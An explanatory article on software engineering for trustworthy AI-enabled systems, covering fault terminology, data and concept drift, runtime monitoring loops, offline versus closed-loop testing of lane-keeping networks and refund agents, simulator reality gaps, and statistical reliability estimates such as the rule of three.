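# Runtime monitoring and repair of AI-enabled systems as a software engineering approach to trustworthiness

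## What monitoring, repair and testing mean for software with a trained component

An AI-enabled system is software in which at least one component got its behaviour from training data instead of a programmer's instructions. The system also includes the ordinary code, hardware and people around that component. To make such a system reliable, engineers do much the same things as with other software, but the trained component makes each of them harder. They test the system, watch it while it runs (runtime monitoring), intervene when something looks wrong, and change it so that the problem does not come back (repair).

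A lane-keeping system holds a car near the centre of its lane. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network, a common research example, takes one camera image and outputs one steering angle. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), a study of testing in driving simulators, describes how engineers train such a network. They record human driving, pair each image with the angle at which the human steered, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the mean squared error. For N images that error is (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)², where aᵢ is the network's angle for image i and hᵢ is the human's. This error doesn't measure whether the car stays in its lane, which depends on many angles in a row, since each angle moves the car and so changes the next image.

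A customer-service agent that can issue refunds is a very different system with similar problems. It is a language model with access to a shop's software. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer-service conversations, gives the agent databases of users, products and orders, tools that look up records, tools that change them, a written policy, and a tool that transfers the customer to a human. Commercial versions exist, including one from Amazon's cloud business that PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covered in December 2026. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes the agent's job as getting the facts from the customer, following the business rules and updating the shop's records before it commits to anything. A wrong refund is more serious than a clumsy sentence because it moves money.

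### Faults, wrong predictions and failures

The standard vocabulary comes from research on fault-tolerant computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, internal or visible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant.

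"Error" is ambiguous here. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 standard, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows, it also covers human actions that produce an incorrect result, and machine-learning researchers use it for the gap between a prediction and a label. "Wrong prediction" is a clearer term for a bad output of the trained component. *TopoMap* (2025) cites a definition by Humbatova and colleagues, under which a trained component has a fault if it is inadequate for its task because of a human mistake in development or training.

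A simulated drive shows the difference between a fault and a failure. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes DAVE-2 driving four laps of a track, in sun, light rain, sun again and then heavy rain. The sunny laps resembled the training data. In light rain the car no longer followed the centre of the road, and in heavy rain at night it drove off. If the lack of rain in the training data counts as the fault, then the fault was present on all four laps and dormant on the two sunny ones. Calling it a fault is debatable, since nobody can photograph every road in every weather. The worse steering in light rain was a failure if the car has to hold a steady line, but not if it only has to stay on the road.

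A car can also leave its lane when the network predicts a good steering angle, because the steering motor reacts late. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) note in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* that a classifier's wrong prediction need not point to a fault either, since a team that accepts a model with 97% accuracy has accepted three wrong answers in a hundred. And small errors in a long run of steering angles, none of which anybody would call wrong, can add up until the car leaves the road. Stocco and Calzana therefore define a network as misbehaving when its outputs cause the system around it to break a requirement.

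*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), which concerns highly automated driving, assigns some safety mechanisms to making the network less prone to wrong outputs and others, in the surrounding system, to keeping a wrong output from becoming a failure. The second kind can be useful even if the network never improves.

### Why ordinary debugging gets stuck

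In conventional software, a mismatch between expected and actual output reveals a fault, and a programmer can trace the path of execution back to the code responsible. A trained network also has code, but that code mostly multiplies numbers. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no particular weight stands for a concept such as "left-hand bend".

Engineers can sometimes trace a trained component's failure to a line of code. Morovati and colleagues place the root causes of such failures in the program code, the software framework beneath it, or the training data. They reproduce a case from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in which a developer could not find the reason for bad performance. The faults were in two lines of the training script, which set the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and the performance metric. Their tool, FL4Deep, examines the whole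 development pipeline. On a set of 100 faulty scripts, it identified loss-function faults with 69% accuracy and data faults with 84%. But an engineer who correctly diagnoses a data fault, such as too few images of sharp bends, still has to collect more data and train again, because there is no faulty line of code to edit.

There is also no complete specification to check the network against. People can specify that the car should stay between the lines and hit nothing, but not the correct steering angle for every possible image. If they could, there would be little reason to train a network.

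This leads to the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, such as a label, a rule or a person. Tests usually have one. In τ-bench it is a target state of the database, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) values the benchmark because comparison with that state leaves no room for subjective judgement. Some room remains, according to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, because small ambiguities in the policy rules or the database targets can change which conversations count as successes. In real use, no one has prepared a target state for the customer's conversation. The problem is harder still for the lane-keeping car. Stocco and Calzana point out that the best steering angle for a new stretch of road is generally unknown, and that even if it were known, it would be hard to decide in advance how large a deviation counts as wrong.

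*Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018), a survey of the field, lists three kinds of check that can stand in for the missing oracle in production. The first is universal requirements, such as that a program must never crash. The second is written conditions that a program can evaluate as it runs, such as that no refund may be larger than the price paid. The third is regularities that a tool infers from past executions, with departures treated as a sign of trouble. Written conditions lead to specification monitors, which compare events or signals with a requirement. Inferred regularities lead to error predictors, which estimate, without knowing the right answer, whether the model is wrong or about to cause a failure.

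A trained component is also subject to drift, because it learns from data collected at some time and place, and conditions later change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry works, distinguishes data drift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), moves away from the training data, from concept drift, in which the distribution of correct answers given an input, P(y|x), changes. The first snow of the winter is data drift for the car. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, the refund agent faces concept drift, because the same message from the same customer now calls for a different reply. In label drift, the mix of answers shifts, for instance because a faulty batch of kettles makes many more refunds legitimate.

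Naveed and colleagues report that true labels are often missing at runtime, so engineers use data drift and label drift as stand-ins for a fall in accuracy. But the incoming messages may look exactly as they did before the change in return policy, and a monitor that only compares inputs with the training data will then not raise an alarm while the agent gives away money.

Testing before release cannot close these gaps by itself. Engineers usually test a model on a held-back part of the dataset, but that part comes from the same source as the training data. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) cite medical networks that mark polyps in images of the gut and whose detection rates dropped significantly when the images came from another medical centre or the lighting changed. They argue for checking the system on the inputs it receives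 in use, so that engineers do not have to guess them in advance.

### Trustworthiness as a property of the system

Software engineers tend to ask whether a system is trustworthy for a stated use, rather than whether a model is trustworthy. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", and add the criterion that the system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. After comparing dependability and trustworthiness side by side, they conclude that the two are essentially the same goal. The word "justifiably" is important because trustworthiness needs reasons, whereas they treat trust as just accepted dependence, and people can accept dependence without thinking or because they have no alternative.

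A model's accuracy is one such reason, but rarely a sufficient one. The same steering network might be acceptable in a shuttle at walking pace and dangerous on a motorway. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that reliable data cannot make up for an unsafe model, faulty software, weak governance or inadequate human oversight. It describes runtime monitoring as necessary but unable to give complete evidence about earlier stages of a system's life. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on the validation of AI agents, criticises most monitoring papers for specifying a local safeguard without connecting it to the requirements, the simulations and the records an auditor would want. Engineers who do connect them produce an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptable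 for its use.

Most of the methods are older than the current interest in AI. Fault tolerance contributed the idea that a system can keep working despite faults if it detects errors and recovers before they turn into failures. It also contributed a measure called coverage, the probability that a protective mechanism works given that a fault or error has occurred. If a car would leave its lane 100 times a year without protection, and detection and recovery together have a coverage of 0.9, it still leaves its lane ten times a year.

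Runtime verification, which took its name from a 2001 workshop, contributed monitors that engineers derive from precise requirements. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues distinguish instrumentation, which extracts observations from the running system, from the monitor itself, which compares those observations with a criterion and returns a verdict.

Automated program repair tools fix code without a programmer, but their patches can pass every test and still be wrong. GenProg, the best-known early tool, takes a program that fails at least one of its tests and deletes, inserts or replaces pieces of code, using material from elsewhere in the same program, until every test passes. In its largest evaluation, it reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Monperrus recounts that other researchers examined GenProg's patches and found most of them incorrect, because the patches exploited weaknesses in the tests.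 Repairing a neural network against a fixed set of images carries the same risk.

### The loop on the road

Research on self-adaptive systems contributed a way to connect these parts. In 2001 IBM warned that computer installations were becoming too complex for people to manage. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by two IBM researchers (Kephart and Chess, 2003), sketched systems that would manage themselves. Each system pairs a managed element, which does the work, with a manager that monitors, analyses, plans and executes in a cycle. All four functions draw on shared knowledge, so the cycle is usually abbreviated as MAPE-K. The original managed elements were things like databases and servers, but a steering network can be one too.

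Suppose the lane-keeping car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when it drives into heavy rain.

The monitor function collects the camera images, steering angles and speed, and computes a score for how much the current image differs from the training images. The analyse function checks whether the score has stayed above a threshold for, say, half a second, because one strange image may be only a flash of sun on a wet road. The plan function chooses whether to alert the driver, slow down, or pull over and stop. The execute function sends the commands to the brakes, the steering or the dashboard. The shared knowledge holds the profile of the training images, the threshold, the requirement to stay in lane and the list of options. The next pass starts with new measurements, which show whether the chosen action helped.

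Monitoring and repair have to work in the time available. If the wheels are 0.8 metres from the line and the car drifts sideways at 0.4 metres per second, it will cross in two seconds, or 50 metres of road. A distracted driver may not react to an alert in that time. For each condition that designers monitor, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical systems, therefore asks them to specify not only a threshold but also the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. It also asks them to plan for failures of the monitor itself, including stale information, wrong thresholds and so many alerts that nobody reads them.

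The loop does not have to be fully automatic. Kephart and Chess expected the first systems to gather information for human administrators, later ones to suggest actions, and still later ones to act by themselves as confidence grew. A refund agent could stay at the middle stage, with a monitor that flags unusual refunds and a clerk who approves them. The loop also needs adjusting for trained components. *Self-Adaptation for Machine Learning Based Systems* lists causes of misbehaviour in such components, tactics for dealing with them, and the resulting changes to MAPE-K.

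### Before release, during a run, between releases

The activities fall at different points in a system's life, and the information available at each point differs a good deal.

| When | Activities | What can serve as an oracle | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Testing the model alone; testing it inside its system, real or simulated; repairing the model | Labels, a simulator's record of crashes, a target database state | Code, training data, weights |
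| During a run | Monitoring; blocking or changing an action; switching to a safer mode | Written rules and estimates, seldom labels | The car's speed and course, a pending refund |
| Between releases | Studying logs; repairing the model; retesting; trying the new version on part of the live traffic | Labels that people add later, complaints, audits | Training data, weights, rules, thresholds |

Researchers use the word "repair" for activities in all three rows of that table, with two meanings. For conventional software, Monperrus distinguishes state repair, which changes a program's state while it executes, from behavioural repair, which changes its code. Researchers also use "healing", "recovery", "patching" and a dozen other names, which adds to the confusion. Stocco and Calzana, for example, write of "healing" when a car returns to a safe state during a drive, with the network's weights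 unchanged.

In software with a trained component, the counterpart of state repair is the repair of a single run. For example, the car slows down in the rain and stays in its lane. The network is unchanged, so in the same rain it will produce the same bad steering angles, and the system will have to recover again. Some runs are easier to repair than others. A shop can often restore a database to an earlier snapshot and cancel a refund that has not yet left the bank, but a car cannot return to where it was two seconds ago, so it has to reach a new safe state.

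Model repair alters the component itself, usually by changing its weights, and so corresponds to behavioural repair. It can't help the run that exposed the problem, but it can help every later run. It can also harm some of them, because a change that corrects the angles in rain may spoil angles that used to be right in sunshine. An input that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong is a regression. Monperrus splits the oracle for repair into one part that detects the original bug and another that checks that the fix has introduced no new ones, which for the car means repeating the laps in sunshine.

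## Testing a model alone and testing it inside a running system

Suppose an engineer has repaired a steering network so that it works in rain and wants to check that it still works in sunshine. In offline testing, the engineer feeds it images recorded on an earlier sunny drive and compares its steering angles with the human driver's. In closed-loop testing, the network steers the car, in a simulator or on a track, and the engineer observes where the car goes.

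The formal difference is where the inputs come from. In offline testing, the images x₁, …, xₙ exist before the test begins. The network f computes an output f(xᵢ) for each, and the engineer measures how far those outputs are from the labels. In closed-loop testing, the engineer fixes only the starting situation s₁. The camera turns situation sₜ into an image xₜ, the network outputs a steering angle f(xₜ), and the car moves under that angle into situation sₜ₊₁, which produces the next image. Every input therefore depends on all of the network's earlier outputs. The engineer usually checks whether the car met a requirement, such as staying in its lane. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) point out in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* that the oracle problem makes prediction error harder to measure, because the images from that drive have no labels.

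Names for these two kinds of testing vary. Driving researchers often call offline testing "open-loop", and Stocco and colleagues use "model-level" and "system-level" testing. Many papers call closed-loop testing "online testing", which is misleading because the term usually refers to simulation before release, not to monitoring a released product or trying it on live traffic.

Some tests close only part of the loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, the images the car receives change as it steers, but the other vehicles replay recorded paths, so they do not brake if the car cuts in front of them.

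Engineers normally do the offline tests first. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) likens them to unit tests in ordinary software, which check one component before engineers assemble the whole system. In practice, engineers need to know how much they can rely on a pass at that stage.

### Three steering networks in 90 scenarios

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues tested two networks both offline and online in 50 scenarios. The two kinds of test disagreed in 44% of scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. Their 2021 study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, extended the comparison to a third network and more scenarios.

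The networks, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public steering challenge that the online-education company Udacity ran in 2016. Like DAVE-2, they steer from camera images. The researchers connected them to PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, and described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as the shape of the road, the weather and the car's speed. They generated 90 scenarios, enough for every pair of attribute values to occur together at least once.

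The offline test used the mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|, where θᵢ is the correct angle for image i and θ̂ᵢ is the network's angle, both scaled so that 1 stands for 25°. The closed-loop test measured the car's maximum distance from the centre of its lane, capped at 1.5 metres and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

To compare steering error with distance off centre, they needed a pass mark for each. On advice from domain experts, they treated a departure of less than about one metre (0.7 on their scale) as safe. They then calculated the steering error that would take a car that far off centre, assuming a speed of 30 km/h and a duration of 2.7 seconds, a conservative figure for a driver's reaction time. The result was 2.5°, or 0.1 on their scale. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and a heading that is off by 2.5° shifts it sideways by 22.5 × sin 2.5°, or 0.98 metres.

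| Network | Passed both tests | Passed offline, unsafe in closed loop | Failed offline, safe in closed loop | Failed both tests | Unsafe scenarios that offline testing caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 36 of 76 (47%) |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 15 of 72 (21%) |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 23 of 76 (30%) |

Offline and online testing disagreed in about 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In 150 of these 152 disagreements, the model passed offline but failed online. The two exceptions were close to both pass marks, and the researchers attributed them to roads too short for the car to drift further.

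### How acceptable errors add up

In one scenario the network was never off by more than 1° on any image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating.

A car with 2.7 metres between its axles is driving on a straight road at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second), and its front wheels always point 1° too far to the right. Its heading therefore turns by 8.33 × tan 1° / 2.7 ≈ 0.054 radians, or 3.1°, every second. After t seconds, it is roughly ½ × 8.33 × 0.054 × t² metres from the centre.

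| Time | Steering error on each image | Heading error | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1° | 3.1° | 0.22 m |
| 2 seconds | 1° | 6.2° | 0.90 m |
| 3 seconds | 1° | 9.3° | 2.0 m |

In an offline test, this network has a mean error of 1°, well below 2.5°. If the same 1° errors alternate between right and left, at 20 images a second, the mean absolute error is unchanged, but after three seconds the car is only about three centimetres off centre. The metric doesn't measure the direction or order of the errors, and the car's path depends on both.

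The calculation also suggests that the offline pass mark was lenient. A car whose heading is off by 2.5° drifts one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, but a car whose front wheels stay 2.5° off drifts about four metres in the same time. A stricter mark would have caught more of the unsafe scenarios. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving it changed the counts, but offline and online results still disagreed in many cases, and offline testing was still the more optimistic of the two.

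A real network sees the lane shift in its images and may steer back, depending on its training. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of current driving models, explains that a network that copies human driving compounds its errors once it leaves the situations the human was in. Good drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road, so their recordings contain few examples of how to come back. Stocco and colleagues therefore also recorded drives in which a human recovered from near the edge.

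### The argument against relying on offline results

The argument has three premises:

1. The safety requirement concerns the car's path, and each steering angle affects both that path and the images that follow.
2. An offline dataset comes from a drive that a human or an autopilot steered, so it mostly lacks the situations into which the network's own errors would take the car.
3. A low average error on that dataset is therefore compatible with leaving the lane, and in the 90 scenarios the two often went together.

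A low offline error therefore does not establish safe operation. This argument applies only when the model's outputs affect its later inputs. Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline testing to be enough for a network that only warns the driver, because its outputs don't steer the car and so its errors cannot build up.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that recorded road users in offline tests cannot react to the car under test. It adds that offline metrics often penalise a manoeuvre just because the human driver chose a different one, so an offline result can also be too pessimistic. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that offline tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction between road users, or the ability to recover.

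Offline testing can still save engineers a lot of time by letting them reject a bad network without simulating it, which took up to 20 or 30 minutes per scenario. Across the three networks, it flagged 76 scenarios, and 74 of them turned out to be unsafe. But the networks drove unsafely in 224 of the 270 runs (83%), so even random flags would mostly have been right. Of the 194 runs that passed offline, 150 (77%) were unsafe, only slightly below the overall rate.

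Ul Haq and colleagues tried to predict when the two modes would agree, so that engineers could skip those simulations. They used one learning algorithm to pick out the attributes that mattered and another to turn them into if-then rules, then ran more simulations until they knew each rule's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. The best rule for predicting agreement applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, but it was right only 71% of the time, which is too low to justify skipping simulations. A rule for predicting disagreement did better for Autumn, where the two modes disagreed 95% of the time on curved roads. For Chauffeur, curves slightly favoured agreement because it handled them badly in both modes. A rule learned from one network may therefore fail for another.

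### A replication with a different answer

Stocco and colleagues repeated the 2019 version of the study and rejected its main finding. They argued that its offline measurements were too crude. The correct angles came from an autopilot that followed its own path, so the network under test may have received quite different images. Averaging over a whole scenario can also hide a short burst of large errors. For example, if a network is off by 1° for 57 seconds and by 10° for the last three, its mean error is 1.45°, which is low enough to pass.

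The researchers trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for a small radio-controlled car and for its simulated copy. Each network had 18 drives without a failure and 18 in which they caused a failure by corrupting the camera images, for instance with artificial fog. They analyzed only the three seconds (63 images) before the car left the road. For each image, they found the most similar training image of the same part of the track and treated the human's steering angle there as correct.

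In simulation, averaging the offline errors over the whole drive missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. Using the three-second window missed only two of Autumn's and none of Chauffeur's. Offline and closed-loop results then agreed in 94% of Autumn's drives and all of Chauffeur's. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% of drives for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur, and most of the disagreements were false alarms. Some arose because the network had a different driving style from the human, for example turning into a bend a little earlier.

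This is good evidence against the part of the original explanation that attributes failures to a long run of tiny errors. In many failures, the network is clearly wrong shortly before the car leaves the road. The corrupted images may exaggerate this pattern, since fog causes large errors directly and makes slow drift less likely.

This result is weaker evidence that offline testing can replace closed-loop testing. Stocco and colleagues knew which three seconds to examine because the car had already failed, and the images they examined came from that same drive. An engineer with only a fixed dataset doesn't know when the car would fail and has no images from that drive. Their method is useful for diagnosing a failed run, and it shows that engineers should look at the worst stretch of a drive as well as the average. They recommend investing in offline and simulated tests without neglecting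 field tests.

### Driving models since then

The networks in the 2021 study only steered, and they came from a 2016 competition. Current driving models plan a path several seconds ahead and respond to traffic, so the study's percentages are of little use for judging them. The gap between results from testing a model alone and testing it inside a running system has persisted, though its size depends on the offline metric.

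Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners that other teams had tested both alone and inside a running system. The traditional offline metric is the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. The closed-loop score came from CARLA, a driving simulator, and combines the share of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between the two was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a better driving score. With so few planners, this correlation is indistinguishable from no relation. The planner UniAD had the smallest distance and the second-worst driving score.

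A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a planned path on its likely consequences:

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC means causing no collision, and DAC means staying on the drivable area. Violating either can reduce the whole score to zero. The remaining terms are the time left before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). Across eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, where 1 would be a perfect match. So an offline test can be fairly informative if it measures the right things.

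One exception was the planner SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and came third overall in NAVSIM, but only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little in the offline score, but over a longer drive it may miss a green light, fall behind and eventually run out of time. They call this the snowball effect and offer it as a plausible but unproven mechanism. Eight planners are also a small sample, and one planner's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs.

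A correlation between offline scores and driving performance across published planners doesn't guarantee that raising one planner's offline score will improve its driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop studies in which offline gains did not reliably improve safety and tuning a planner on offline rewards could trade safety margin for progress. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts a commercial driver-assistance model, also finds that near-human NAVSIM scores only weakly reflect closed-loop ability. However, Wang and colleagues cite a study by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which prediction error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as the team scaled up one family of models. The relationship did not hold between families. An offline score is therefore most useful for comparing closely related models. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* sensibly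 asks for at least one test on real recordings and one in which other traffic reacts.

### From the simulator to a physical car

Closed-loop tests before release mostly take place in simulators, so their results depend on how well the simulator imitates cameras, vehicles and other people. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes two kinds of harm from inaccurate simulation. Tests miss failures and create false confidence when the simulator is easier than reality. If it is harder than reality, or just odd, engineers get false alarms and waste time on faults the real car does not have.

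Ul Haq and colleagues checked their simulator before relying on it by matching simulated image sequences with real ones. The networks' mean errors on the two differed by about 0.7° for Autumn, 2.0° for Chauffeur and 0.6° for Komanda. They took this as support for using simulated images, although for Chauffeur the difference exceeded 2.5° in a third of the pairs. Similar prediction errors also do not guarantee similar test verdicts. *Two is Better Than One* cites an experiment in which three lane-keeping networks produced statistically indistinguishable steering angles on a small physical car and on its simulated copy. Yet Stocco and colleagues, citing *Mind the Gap!* (2021), their earlier study with a 1:16-scale car, put the transferability between virtual and physical testing at only 60%.

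In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on a small car that drove around indoor tracks with obstacles. One was a DAVE-2 network, and the other was a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. They repeated the drives in simulation and in two hybrid set-ups. In one, the physical car moved but the driving system received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the car's real sensor data.

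| Drives that ended in a failure | Physical car | Full simulation | Physical car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| DAVE-2, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

DAVE-2 failed in simulation on a track that it could drive in reality, and passed in simulation in a room where it failed every physical run. To find the cause of its failures, the modular system was tested with the true positions of the obstacles instead of its own detections. It then completed all eight physical drives, so the fault lay in perception. This fault had not appeared in simulation because the simulator supplied clean sensor data.

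The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate, as it travelled 30% further than the physical car at the same throttle. But using a physical car with simulated sensors did not correct the verdicts, while using real sensor data largely did. The car was toy-sized and each condition had only a handful of runs, so the rates will not carry over to traffic. The finding that sensor data affected the verdicts more than motion did is still useful to anyone deciding which part of a simulator to improve.

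More realistic images may not be enough to close the gap between simulation and real driving. Three quarters of the studies reviewed by Lambertenghi and colleagues try to reduce this gap, but only 61 of the 235 report measurements from more than one of the categories of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not establish which differences change a test's result. Road testing cannot realistically replace simulation, because showing that a system's fatality rate matches that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and a software change can require new evidence.

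### Agents that take many steps

Language-model agents can also be tested either offline or in a closed loop. An offline test gives the refund agent a question or a fixed conversation history and checks its next answer. In a closed-loop test such as τ-bench, a simulated customer reacts to whatever the agent writes.

An agent that handles each step correctly with probability 0.99 and never recovers from a mistake completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. An agent with a probability of 0.999 per step completes it about 95% of the time. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that slight gains on benchmarks of short tasks can conceal large gains in the length of task a model can complete.

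That paper found that models, including larger ones, became more likely to err once their earlier errors were in the conversation, even when they were given the plan and the knowledge. Multiplying probabilities misses this effect because it assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't make the next step harder. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect and allowed much longer tasks. Much as with the car, the agent's mistakes become part of its next input, and a test on correct conversations never includes them. If the agent looks up the wrong order early on, every later step can be reasonable for that order and the customer still gets the wrong refund.

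Recovery from errors matters as much as accuracy. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, found that a single step that a model consistently gets wrong can make success practically impossible, even if the model is competent at all the others. A majority vote over several attempts does not help, because the attempts share the mistake. The problem is also hard to see in an average over single answers, because one bad step among hundreds hardly lowers the average.

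*Beyond Component Testing* maps 262 papers on validating agents and finds 105 mainly about behaviour but only 14 about whether behaviour stays acceptable over time, as the agent's memory, its software and the workflow around it change. It also notes that an agent can take different steps from the same starting point on different runs, so one successful run proves little. Simulated customers, like simulated roads, can differ from real ones. Real customers mistype order numbers, change their minds and sometimes lie, so an agent that does well with a cooperative simulation may not do well with them.

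## Testing after release, on real use

Some failures only appear after release, so engineers keep testing a system while people use it. A shop with an AI agent that handles refunds might have clerks check 500 of last month's refund conversations against its policy. If they find six wrong refunds, the agent's failure rate was about 1.2%, or between 0.4% and 2.6% allowing for sampling error.

Unlike that figure, a runtime monitor is meant to show whether a customer's current conversation is going wrong, while there is still time to stop the refund. Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring as an extension of testing to the running system, and the two can share data. But the number of alarms doesn't measure the failure rate. If 1.2% of refunds are wrong, a monitor that catches half of those and flags 1% of the correct ones will raise an alarm in about 1.6% of conversations, and most of its alarms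 will be false.

### The operational profile

How often a system fails depends on what people ask of it. The operational profile is the distribution of inputs and situations in real use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns workflows built from several language-model agents, divides all possible demands (complete inputs to the workflow) into K kinds and writes the profile as their probabilities p₁, …, p_K. For the refund agent, a demand could be one customer's case. The kinds should reflect difficulty, for example through the type of task or how much evidence the agent has.

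If demands of kind k make up a share pₖ of all demands, and the agent fails on a share fₖ of them, its overall failure rate is Σ pₖfₖ. Suppose 98% of demands concern domestic orders, where the agent fails once in 50,000, and 2% concern foreign orders, where it fails once in 500. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.00002 + 0.02 × 0.002, or about one failure in 17,000 demands. Two thirds of the failures come from the rare foreign orders.

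With the same sum, engineers can test foreign orders heavily without overstating how common they are. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) compares each class's share of the test cases with its modelled share of real use, then reweights the results to correct for the difference.

The shares usually come from a usage log, and a short log leaves them uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a statistical model that gives a range instead of a single figure. If m of the M cases in the log concern foreign orders, the estimated share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight the assessor gives to prior belief. With s = 2, a log with two foreign orders in 100 cases gives a range of 2.0% to 3.9%. At the upper end, the agent would fail once in about 10,000 cases instead of once in 17,000. A log of 10,000 cases with the same proportions narrows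 the range to between 2.00% and 2.02%.

### Thirty thousand runs without a failure

Suppose the shop wants evidence that its agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases, and has so far seen no failures. If the agent fails with probability x on each run and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ, the formula from which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) starts. An upper bound on x is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

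(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − x) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so if a system runs n times without failing, the 95% upper bound x on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 runs gives a bound of about 1 in 100, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A shop whose clerks check 1,000 cases a week would need about 30 weeks to check that many.

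If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, points out that earlier work in its tradition dealt with systems such as nuclear protection, where testers expect no failures, whereas AI systems do fail in operation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the formula n ≥ (z/d)² p̂ for the number of runs needed to estimate a rate p̂ to within a margin d, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the agent fails once in 20,000 cases and the margin is also 1 in 20,000, the shop would need about 77,000 runs.

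The "95%" means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a view of how likely each failure rate was before the test, and few assessors can defend a complete one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* requires much less from them, mainly how confident they were before the test that the system met its target. It then considers every prior that fits those answers and reports the lowest resulting confidence.

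The rule of three rests on several assumptions, and the refund agent could break any of them.

The runs have to be independent. If the 30,000 cases are 3,000 situations that each occurred ten times, and the agent always handles repeats the same way, the shop has only 3,000 independent results and a bound of 1 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independent, identically distributed runs can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software whose failure probability is too high can still be very likely to complete a long test without a failure. They propose quantifying doubts about the assumption and including them in the calculation.

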